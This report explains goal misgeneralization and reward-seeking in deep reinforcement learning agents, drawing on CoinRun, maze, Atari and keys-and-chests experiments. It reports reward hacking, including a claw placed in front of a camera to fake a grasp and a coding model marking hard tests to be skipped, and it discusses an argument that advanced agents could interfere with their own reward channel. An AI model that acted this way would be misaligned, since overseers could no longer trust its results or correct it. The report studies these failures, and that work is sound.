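# Do deep reinforcement learning agents keep pursuing their training reward in new situations?

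## What would it mean for an agent to keep pursuing its training reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a score, called the reward. A training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, steer simulated robots and, more recently, write code and answer questions. Most of these agents eventually encounter situations that their training did not contain. An agent may then pursue the thing that earned it reward in training, or something that merely happened to accompany that thing.

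The standard description has only a few parts. The environment is the system the agent interacts with, such as a game. At each time step the agent observes the environment, takes an action and receives a single number, the reward, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lays out. A fixed rule, the reward function, computes that number from what has just happened, and the training reward is the number this rule assigns to the agent's behaviour during training. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Usually later rewards count for less:

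return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives 50 steps in the future counts for about 6, and one that arrives 100 steps in the future counts for about 3.7.

The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In a deep agent, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights, so the agent acts haphazardly at first. After it plays a batch of episodes, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that actions which preceded better returns than expected become more likely in similar situations. Many agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and so provides the expected return. This cycle repeats many times, and when training ends the weights stay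 fixed. The agent keeps its policy but no longer receives the reward, unless someone gives it the score as an input.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* states that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. These are fair descriptions of what the training algorithm optimizes for, but we have to test whether they also describe what the trained network does in an unfamiliar environment.

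### One game, two policies

The best-known check uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their training levels, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else, and touching the coin ends the episode.

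Imagine two policies that such training could produce. "Go to the coin" finds the coin on the screen and heads for it. "Go right" heads for the right-hand end and ignores the coin. Both jump over crates equally well, and each dies in one level out of ten. Then someone moves the coin to a random spot that the agent can reach.

| Policy | Average return, coin at the right-hand end (training) | Average return, coin moved |
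|---|---|---|
| "Go to the coin" | 9 | 9 |
| "Go right" | 9 | 3 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

In the moved-coin levels, "go right" still survives nine times out of ten. In three of those nine its path happens to cross the coin, and in the other six it runs past the coin to the wall. The 3 in the table therefore reflects luck rather than a weak interest in coins, since "go right" would have earned the same 3 if the coin were invisible. The loss can also be measured as regret, the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return possible in the same situation. The best possible return here is 10, so the regret of "go right" rises from 1 to 7.

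The training algorithm uses only the first column of numbers, where the two policies score the same. Discounting doesn't separate them, because both take the same route in the same number of steps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

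Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets afterwards. The reward function still applies after this particular shift, because it gives ten for touching the coin, wherever the coin lies, and nothing for anything else. Anyone can therefore compute the return in the new levels and see whether the agent is still collecting the reward it was trained to collect.

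The definite answer comes from the game's code, which the agent never saw. The agent received images and the learning algorithm received rewards, and a rule that paid 10 for reaching the right-hand end would have produced the same rewards on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their training levels underspecify the link between situation and reward, and that the wrong goal is unavoidable if the learning algorithm's biases don't match what the designers meant. So "wrong" here means contrary to the rule the designers wrote, and doesn't imply that the agent overlooked evidence. That rule is still the relevant one for anyone who has to rely on the agent.

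Other shifts make it unclear what the reward rule is. In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. As they note, choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers meant to reward reaching lines rather than yellow things. Language models can present a harder case. A model might learn to seek the approval of its grader, the process that scores its output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this approval is undefined when no grader is present. The coin game is a good place to start because it has neither problem.

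### Three things that can happen

After the shift, the agent may simply carry on pursuing the coin. It goes wherever the coin is and its return holds up.

The agent may also stop doing anything competent, which is called a capability failure. For example, it might get stuck against the first crate because it memorized a sequence of moves that no longer fits. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

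The agent may instead stay competent but pursue a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. For example, it may clear every obstacle and dodge every enemy, but run past the coin to the wall. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that machine-learning systems of all kinds behave unpredictably outside their training data, but that reinforcement learning can produce agents whose behaviour there remains coherent and directed at a goal.

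An agent's behavioural objective is the reward function that best describes what it appears to be optimizing. For "go right", this would be something like "10 for reaching the right-hand end". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that calls for similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing level, since pursuing the proxy goal there earns clearly less than pursuing the coin. An observer can't tell which goal the agent has from a level with the coin at the far right.

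Saying that an agent "pursues" the right-hand end describes its behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition explicitly requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire for it. Whether the agent has either is a separate question. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If the coin sits on a ledge higher than the agent has learned to jump, running past it is not evidence about the agent's goals, and Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

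We can't distinguish the second outcome from the third by return alone, because an agent stuck against a crate and an agent sprinting for the wall both collect few coins. We have to watch them play. The difference matters because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas the danger from a broken agent is limited to accidents. The two failures also have different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts the reward for each result. Improving the first model should make the agent less likely to break down, but if the reward model is skewed, better predictions only help the agent plan more competently towards the wrong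 goal.

### The coin, or the number?

So far, "pursuing the reward" has meant pursuing the coin, the object the agent is rewarded for touching. It can also mean pursuing the reward signal itself, the number the agent receives when it touches the coin. People often switch between these meanings, which causes some of the disagreements over whether trained agents "want reward".

A modified level would distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that pursues the reward signal. Suppose the path forks. The upper branch has a coin that is disconnected from the scoring, so touching it adds nothing to the score. The lower branch has no coin, only a switch that adds 10 to the score. An agent that knows all this goes up if it pursues the coin and down if it pursues the signal. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes much the same distinction, reserving the term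 "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

The ordinary game never offers that choice. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 in every level, wherever the coin lies, so an agent that fetches a moved coin passes the test under both meanings, and it could be pursuing either the coin or the reward signal. An agent that runs past a coin within its reach is not pursuing the coin. It isn't collecting the signal either, though it could in principle be pursuing the signal and be mistaken about where to get it. Højmark and colleagues mention that kind of error in language models, which can be wrong about whether a grader is present and what it rewards. The idea seems far-fetched to me for a small network that receives only the pixels of a game, but not for a model trained on text that describes how engineers train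 such models.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that has to work out its goal from its observations. The paper distinguishes the message (the reward) from its referent (whatever the reward was meant to indicate). The agent can never determine from its observations which of the two is its goal. It may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute that conclusion, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere with how the reward reaches it.

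Turner's essay, which is about networks trained by the usual methods, concludes instead that such agents will not, in general, come to value the reward signal above all else. Part of the case is that training which selects for reward selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, then selecting agents that get reward also means selecting agents that reach red objects. In the coin game, the coin, the right-hand end and the signal all occur together, so the fact that training favours high returns is no more reason to expect an agent to value the signal than to expect it to value the coin or the right-hand end. This argument doesn't rule out that the agent will value the signal. Cohen and colleagues show what an ideal reasoner could not rule out, but this doesn't establish what a trained network will learn.

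Højmark and colleagues treat the reward process as one more proxy that a policy might track, like running to the right. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is narrower than Turner's "reward optimizer" in one respect, since an agent can meet Turner's definition without explicitly representing reward. Neither definition covers an agent that merely earns high reward, which a policy can do at every turn without representing reward at all.

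### When the reward function itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that the designers wanted the agent to collect coins and wrote a rule that rewards it for doing so, but often the rule doesn't match what the designers want. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match its designer's actual preferences, and they call it reward hacking when a policy exploits the mismatch to gain high reward. In their example, human supervisors trained a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it.

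Suppose the programmer of the coin game forgets to end the episode at the coin, and the agent gets a reward of 10 every time it touches the coin. The agent hops on and off the coin until time runs out. Nobody wanted this behaviour, but it earns a very high return because the reward was misspecified. With "go right", the reward function is fine, but the agent scores badly on it. Langosco and colleagues use the same test to separate the two problems. Unwanted behaviour with a high score points to misspecification, while in goal misgeneralization the score on the training reward is poor.

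Shah and colleagues distinguish the two faults using three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they build in, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Correcting the reward function would stop the hopping, but the "go right" agent already has a correct one and needs different levels or a different way of learning from them.

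Reward hacking doesn't imply that an agent is pursuing the reward signal, either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the blog post that accompanies a paper by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes a coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. It could do this out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about how its work is scored.

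Outside simple games, it can be hard to tell whether a model has learned the wrong goal or is doing what its training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps training contained few harmful requests, and the model learned "give an informative answer" where its designers meant "give an informative answer to harmless questions". That would be goal misgeneralization. But its raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might well have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the model was doing what it had been rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were probably noisy, with some raters on each side, and Shah and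 colleagues leave the case undecided.

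## Do agents usually break down when the environment changes?

Most research on trained agents in new environments has measured how far their scores fall, not what the agents were pursuing, and even that research started late. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that popular benchmarks such as Atari video games test a policy in the same environment it was trained in, whereas most of machine learning tests on separate data. When researchers did change the environment, policies did badly after even slight adjustments. They often failed when only the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its starting conditions, had changed.

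The usual yardstick comes from the rest of machine learning:

generalization gap = average return on training levels − average return on new levels

"Zero-shot" in the survey's title means that the agent gets no further training before the test. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying only on the gap between training and test performance. An agent that acts at random everywhere has a gap of zero. If the new levels are harder, the gap will grow for reasons unrelated to the agent.

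### New levels of the same game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun as a test of competence. A program generates the game's levels, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted, some for training and others for testing. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, where it encountered about two million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of two neural networks, a small one and a larger one.

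| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

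*Averages over five training runs, from Cobbe and colleagues.*

After training on 100 levels, the agents solved nearly all of those levels and about two thirds of new ones. Two thirds is a weaker result than it seems, because an agent can collect many of CoinRun's coins without seeing the game. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on a slightly different version of CoinRun with its view of the game blanked out. It still averaged 5 out of a possible 10, presumably by running right and jumping. If a blind agent would do about as well in the older version, the agents trained on 100 levels were only about a third of the way from blind play to perfect play.

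These failures were almost certainly failures of capability. The coin was at the far right in the new levels too, so even an agent that had only learned to go right would have collected it unless it died or ran out of time on the way. For the same reason, the 97.8% in the table shows that the agent could get through unfamiliar levels, but not that it was pursuing the coin.

In the other two games in the CoinRun paper, training on more levels also narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones, but the number of levels needed to close it varied. In one game, the agent collects coins scattered over platforms. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting them all earns 9 more. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the averages were 11.7 and 11.4. In the other game, the agent moves through a maze and sees only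 the nearby cells. Training on 16,000 levels, which was plenty for CoinRun, still left a gap of about 12 percentage points, and the gap disappeared only at around 128,000 levels.

The 2019 paper extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to the small sets, meaning that they learned those particular levels rather than how to play. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. Larger networks did better on new levels, as they had in CoinRun.

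One experiment in that paper imitates the way researchers had long trained agents on Atari. The agent played through levels in a fixed order, always starting from the first and continuing until it failed. In most games, training scores rose steadily and the agents became competent over the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues then tested the agents on levels in random order and found that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

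These results are evidence of breakdown, but also the best evidence that agents don't have to break down. Agents trained with an ordinary algorithm on enough varied levels played unseen CoinRun levels as well as familiar ones. Cobbe and his co-authors also narrowed the gap without adding levels, for example by covering random patches of the image during training or by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. But the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. Only the layouts were new. The obstacles, the rules and the position of the coin followed the same pattern, so the results don't show what happens when that pattern changes.

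### Slightly altered games

Researchers can change the pattern by altering the game after training. But an altered game may simply be harder, and then a human player's score would fall too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that make Atari games easier, or at least no harder. The researchers don't have the games' source code, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. It offers more than 200 variations of over 30 games.

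In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a highway, and one variation stops all the cars. A variation of Frostbite lines up the ice blocks that the player has to jump across and stops them from drifting. In Space Invaders, variations shift the protective shields sideways by one or three pixels, which many people wouldn't notice.

The researchers tested agents trained with several widely used algorithms, each for 200 million frames on the original game. They also recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played another 15 minutes of it for a score, and then played a variation for 15 minutes.

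People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The trained agents' scores fell on most of the 15 variations. The agent that held up best among those that learn directly from the screen, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of them. (The larger network in the CoinRun experiments was a version of IMPALA's.)

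Blüml and colleagues selected these 15 variations because they expected people to do well on them and most agents did badly, so "10 out of 15" is not the rate at which agents fail in altered games. The comparison also somewhat favours people, who all played the variation after about half an hour of practice and could keep learning while playing it, whereas the agents' weights stayed fixed. Neither point explains why an agent that can cross a busy road does worse on an empty one, but both make the size of the difference between people and agents hard to interpret.

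The wider test, on 17 games and about 30 variations, is a better guide to how common the problem is. Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the variations overall. IMPALA's average fell a long way from a very high starting point, but it stayed above the scores of expert human players on the original games, so "breakdown" seems too strong a word for that drop.

Some of the failures also seem to start with how ordinary agents process the image. In the same study, some agents received a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and sizes, instead of the raw image. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, although most gameplay changes still did. A better description of the scene would therefore fix part of the problem. The best object-based agent, whose policy is a decision tree rather than a large network, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 selected variations.

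### Two plain breakdowns

In an example from Langosco and colleagues' slides, a CoinRun agent breaks down when the contrast changes, even though the level, the coin's position and the controls stay the same. The slides present this as an illustration and don't measure how often it happens or how much contrast an agent can tolerate.

The other case, from Shah and colleagues, is an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes from episode to episode. It earns a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere. In training, it learned to do this well in a landscape full of obstacles. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

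Shah and colleagues note that an agent in this world that does nothing or moves at random usually gets a reward of 0 or 1. When the trained agent's view is the right way up but it follows a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, its reward falls well below zero. The agent therefore scores higher when it gets stuck than when it competently follows the wrong partner.

### What a lower score leaves open

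That example shows that the size of a fall in score doesn't identify the failure. CoinRun's scoring hides the difference even more thoroughly. As Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, note, hitting a monster and running out of time both score 0. Compare the earlier "go right" policy with an agent that does head for the moved coin but has become clumsy:

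| Agent | Gets the coin | Dies or gets stuck | Reaches the end without the coin | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy coin-seeker | 30 | 70 | 0 | 3 |
| "Go right" | 30 | 10 | 60 | 3 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only: outcomes in 100 levels with the coin moved.*

Only a record of how each episode ended tells these two agents apart.

Sometimes even a full record of the agent's behaviour is ambiguous. In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that learned to work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Common tools for showing which parts of the image affect an agent's choices highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be watching the right things. But when the researchers kept the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball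 was travelling towards the agent, the agents' scores dropped.

Blüml and colleagues call policies like this misaligned and say that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. In this report's terms, their behaviour looks more like a capability failure than a wrong goal. The agent used the opponent's paddle as a source of information about the ball, and when that information became unreliable, it could no longer return the ball. The behaviour would also fit an agent that was competently pursuing the goal of keeping level with the opponent's paddle, but by that reasoning almost any mistaken use of evidence would count as a wrong goal.

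Kangaroo shows a different complication. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey, and cite this as a mismatch with human goals. But the game awards points for punching monkeys, so an agent that fights them may be pursuing exactly what its training rewarded, and the fault could lie in the reward. Removing the monkeys would also remove a source of points, which alone could lower an agent's score.

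Shah and colleagues suggest another way to test whether an agent still has a skill. By their provisional definition, a model is capable of a task in a new setting if it can learn to do the task well there with only a little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. An agent that runs past the coin already had the necessary skills if it needs only brief retraining to start collecting it, but not if it has to learn to jump again. This test takes more work than watching a video, and the large benchmarks described above didn't include it.

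### How often does each failure happen?

None of these studies counts both kinds of failure across many different environments. Langosco and colleagues count both, but only in CoinRun, and in different levels for each. They count capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck, in levels like those used in training, which typically have the coin at the end, and goal misgeneralization, where the agent reaches the end but misses the coin, in levels with a randomly placed coin. These counts are useful for comparing agents, but not for telling which failure is more common after a change, because the capability failures come from levels in which little or nothing has changed.

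*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a broad count. The researchers trained 108 agents to find one or two particular objects, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes that contained two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

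The agents had fairly consistent preferences in such mazes, even though training had done nothing to determine how they should choose between two unfamiliar objects. For each agent, the researchers used some of the pairs to give every object a single score. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This is good evidence against general breakdown, at least in these mazes, but it doesn't show how often the agents failed, since an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could still run out of time in many episodes. The change was also a mild test of the agents' skills, because only the objects were new and the mazes were of a familiar kind. Each agent came from a single training run, although the large number of agents partly makes up for that.

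*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) classifies errors differently. It examines language-model agents after reinforcement learning, both in the environments they trained in and in others. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the agents' errors into eight types, including misread instructions, failed actions and faulty logic. Overconfidence, in which the agent neglects to check its work, accounted for more than 10% of errors in every scenario. In a search task, guessing or making things up accounted for 23.8% of errors in the familiar setting and 21.2% in the unfamiliar one, so the change of environment can't be the main cause of these errors. Overall, the mix of errors differed between familiar and unfamiliar environments. But a misread instruction might reflect poor comprehension or a different goal, and the eight types don't distinguish between the two.

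Published examples can't establish how often agents break down, because researchers choose them to make a point. Blüml and colleagues looked for changes that would expose weaknesses. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so these examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. Two of their cases came from systems that other researchers had built for other purposes, which at least shows that the problem can arise without anyone setting it up. They leave undecided whether one of the two, the InstructGPT case, is goal misgeneralization.

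Only some agents usually break down when the environment changes. An agent trained on a few hundred levels will often fail on new levels of the same game, mostly because it lacks the skill to play them. Agents trained on thousands of varied levels have little trouble with new levels from the same source. Most agents still score lower when the game is altered, but the studies that show this don't establish how much of the drop comes from missing skills.

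Whether an agent breaks down or competently pursues the wrong goal probably also depends on how varied its training was. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough to produce robust skills, since an agent without them tends to break down instead. By default, their own agents trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Cobbe and his co-authors needed to close the gap in Procgen. These agents would have counted as successes on the older benchmarks. Training on more varied levels of the ordinary kind might therefore reduce total failures while increasing the share in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal, though nobody has measured this share across many games.

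Shah and colleagues suggest a way to measure how often a changed environment leads to a competent agent with the wrong goal. Researchers could list the features that never vary during training, such as the position of the coin or the colour of the background, then change them one at a time after training and record what fraction of the changes has this result. Recording how many changes lead to a breakdown would take little extra effort, and it would put both failures on the same scale for the first time.

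## What do agents pursue when the rewarded object is moved?

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in four small games and then changed one regular feature of each game. After the change, the agents in each game stayed largely competent and seemed to pursue a proxy goal. The researchers posted the first version as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) and published a revised version in 2022.

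| Experiment | Rewarded in training | Change at test | What the agents mostly did | Kind of proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random spot | Ran to the right-hand end | A direction |
| Maze I | Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random spot | Went to the top right corner | A place |
| Maze II | Reaching a yellow line in a random spot | A yellow gem and a red line instead | Went to the yellow gem | A visual feature |
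| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys, including useless ones | A means to an end |

*Summarized from Langosco and colleagues.*

All four games are altered versions of games in Procgen. The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. By default, training lasted 200 million time steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network has no memory, so it chooses each action using only the current picture. In the main tests, the agents had never seen the altered levels before. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

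### The coin

In the CoinRun test levels, the agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. If an agent missed the coin, the episode was still running when it reached the end wall. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows an agent with the same amount of training that keeps jumping against this wall while the coin is in view behind the agent. Training may hardly have required the agent to walk left, so its failure to turn back is weaker evidence about its goal than its running past coins it could easily have reached.

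How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is pursuing the coin, because many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. They also ran a simple program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, and it got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

With so many levels, the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points over the random program is too large to come from chance differences in the levels it played. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent led because it avoided monsters and lava and didn't get stuck, which would take it past more of the places where a coin might be. Skill makes a much larger difference in ordinary levels, where the best-trained agents of Cobbe and his co-authors did almost twice as well as the blind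 one. The versions of the game differ in detail, but an agent that used its skill to get coins should have beaten the random program by much more than four points.

Langosco and colleagues used a different method to account for coins touched by accident. They measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, as a baseline for an agent that ignores the coin completely. The trained agents' rate of goal misgeneralization was lower than this baseline even when the coin had always been at the end in training.

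The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the agents had a weak tendency to go to coins, which their tendency to run right usually overwhelmed. Or the gap may come from how the researchers counted. Suppose that in 100 levels an agent touches 40 coins by accident, reaches the end without the coin in 54 levels and dies in the other 6. It has missed 60 coins, but the researchers would count only 54 of those misses as goal misgeneralization, because they treat deaths as failures of capability. If the baseline includes all 60, the agent's 54 will fall below it even though the coin didn't affect its path.

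Armstrong and colleagues' scores don't show which of these explanations is right. They note that their scores are quite different from those in the earlier paper, and that one of its authors confirmed the two teams used different baselines. They also had a stake in the comparison, since they were promoting a proprietary algorithm as a remedy for the standard agent's failure.

The basic finding also holds for other agents. When Shah and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level, their agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. The original team also tested a CoinRun agent that another group had trained and published. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) reports that it behaved just like their own. Jacob Hilton commented on that post that the borrowed agent had trained on an older version of CoinRun with slightly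 different graphics. It therefore faced unfamiliar graphics as well as a moved coin, and still reached the end of the level. Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

### The corner

In Maze I, the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze. The original Procgen game puts the cheese in a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested it in the original game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

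Koch and colleagues had described this behaviour, like running right in CoinRun, as a simple rule about which way to move. The 2022 version treats the corner as a location instead, which seems better to me. The route to the top right corner can go left or down, and some turnings are dead ends, so an agent that only preferred to move up and right would often get stuck. An agent that repeatedly reaches the corner in new mazes has learned to find a route to a place.

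In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5×5 region at the top right, rather than in a single corner square. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

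Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice between the cheese and the corner using three distances: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork still helped to predict the choice after they allowed for the number of steps, which would not happen if the choice depended only on the length of the path. They conclude that seeing the cheese close by draws the agent towards it. In some other mazes, the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

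This doesn't contradict the result for the fixed corner, because the two agents' training differed. When the cheese can lie anywhere in a 5×5 region, going to the corner only brings the agent near it. The agent still has to find the cheese to collect the reward, so training rewarded some cheese-seeking. But this second agent's behaviour is hard to describe with a single proxy goal. "Go to the cheese if it's close, otherwise go to the corner" would be a better summary, though it still leaves many of the agent's choices unexplained.

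### The yellow gem

In Maze II, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random spot in each maze, so its position couldn't serve as a proxy for the reward. At test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both in random spots. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went for the gem. They reported a rate of 89% from 102 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 94%.

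That 89% leaves out cases in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, since touching the line there doesn't show a preference for it. Likewise, if the gem blocks the only route to the line, the agent will touch the gem first whichever object it is after. Such mazes would push the rate up somewhat unless the researchers also left them out.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and found a more serious problem. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. This erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. So in many mazes the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

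For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that each object vanishes independently, that the agent goes to the visible object when it can see only one, and that it is equally likely to reach either first when it can see neither. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem first in about 65% of mazes, and one that always chose the gem when both were visible would do so in about 85%. The observed 89% is much closer to the second figure, so the colour preference was probably real, though the raw figure overstates how often the agent had a choice.

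To remove this problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible in the smaller picture, used only 5×5 mazes, and changed the layouts so that neither object could block the way to the other. Their first agent in this set-up again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They trained 100 agents this way, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, but several competent agents had no preference.

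An invisible object also served as a baseline. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of mazes because it was in the way. In mazes this small, reaching one object first 80% of the time is therefore as strong a preference as the test can show.

The preference for the gem also depended on the colour of the line. When the researchers tested the agents with a green line instead of a red one, many chose the line over the yellow gem because of how computer images encode colour. The proxy goal in Maze II is therefore a visual feature, but one narrower than a general preference for colour over shape. Koch and colleagues had similarly reported that an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. That supports the importance of colour in the original mazes, but they didn't test a green gem.

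Maze II is also the least clear failure of the four, because its test levels contain no yellow line for the agent to reach, whereas those in CoinRun and Maze I still contain the rewarded object.

### The spare keys

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze with keys and locked chests. It picks up keys by touching them, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, and an agent that looked for keys and opened chests along the way did well. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

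The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes it never opened that chest. The game displays the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. Langosco and colleagues summarize its goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". The agent had learned to keep collecting keys even after they stopped helping it get the reward.

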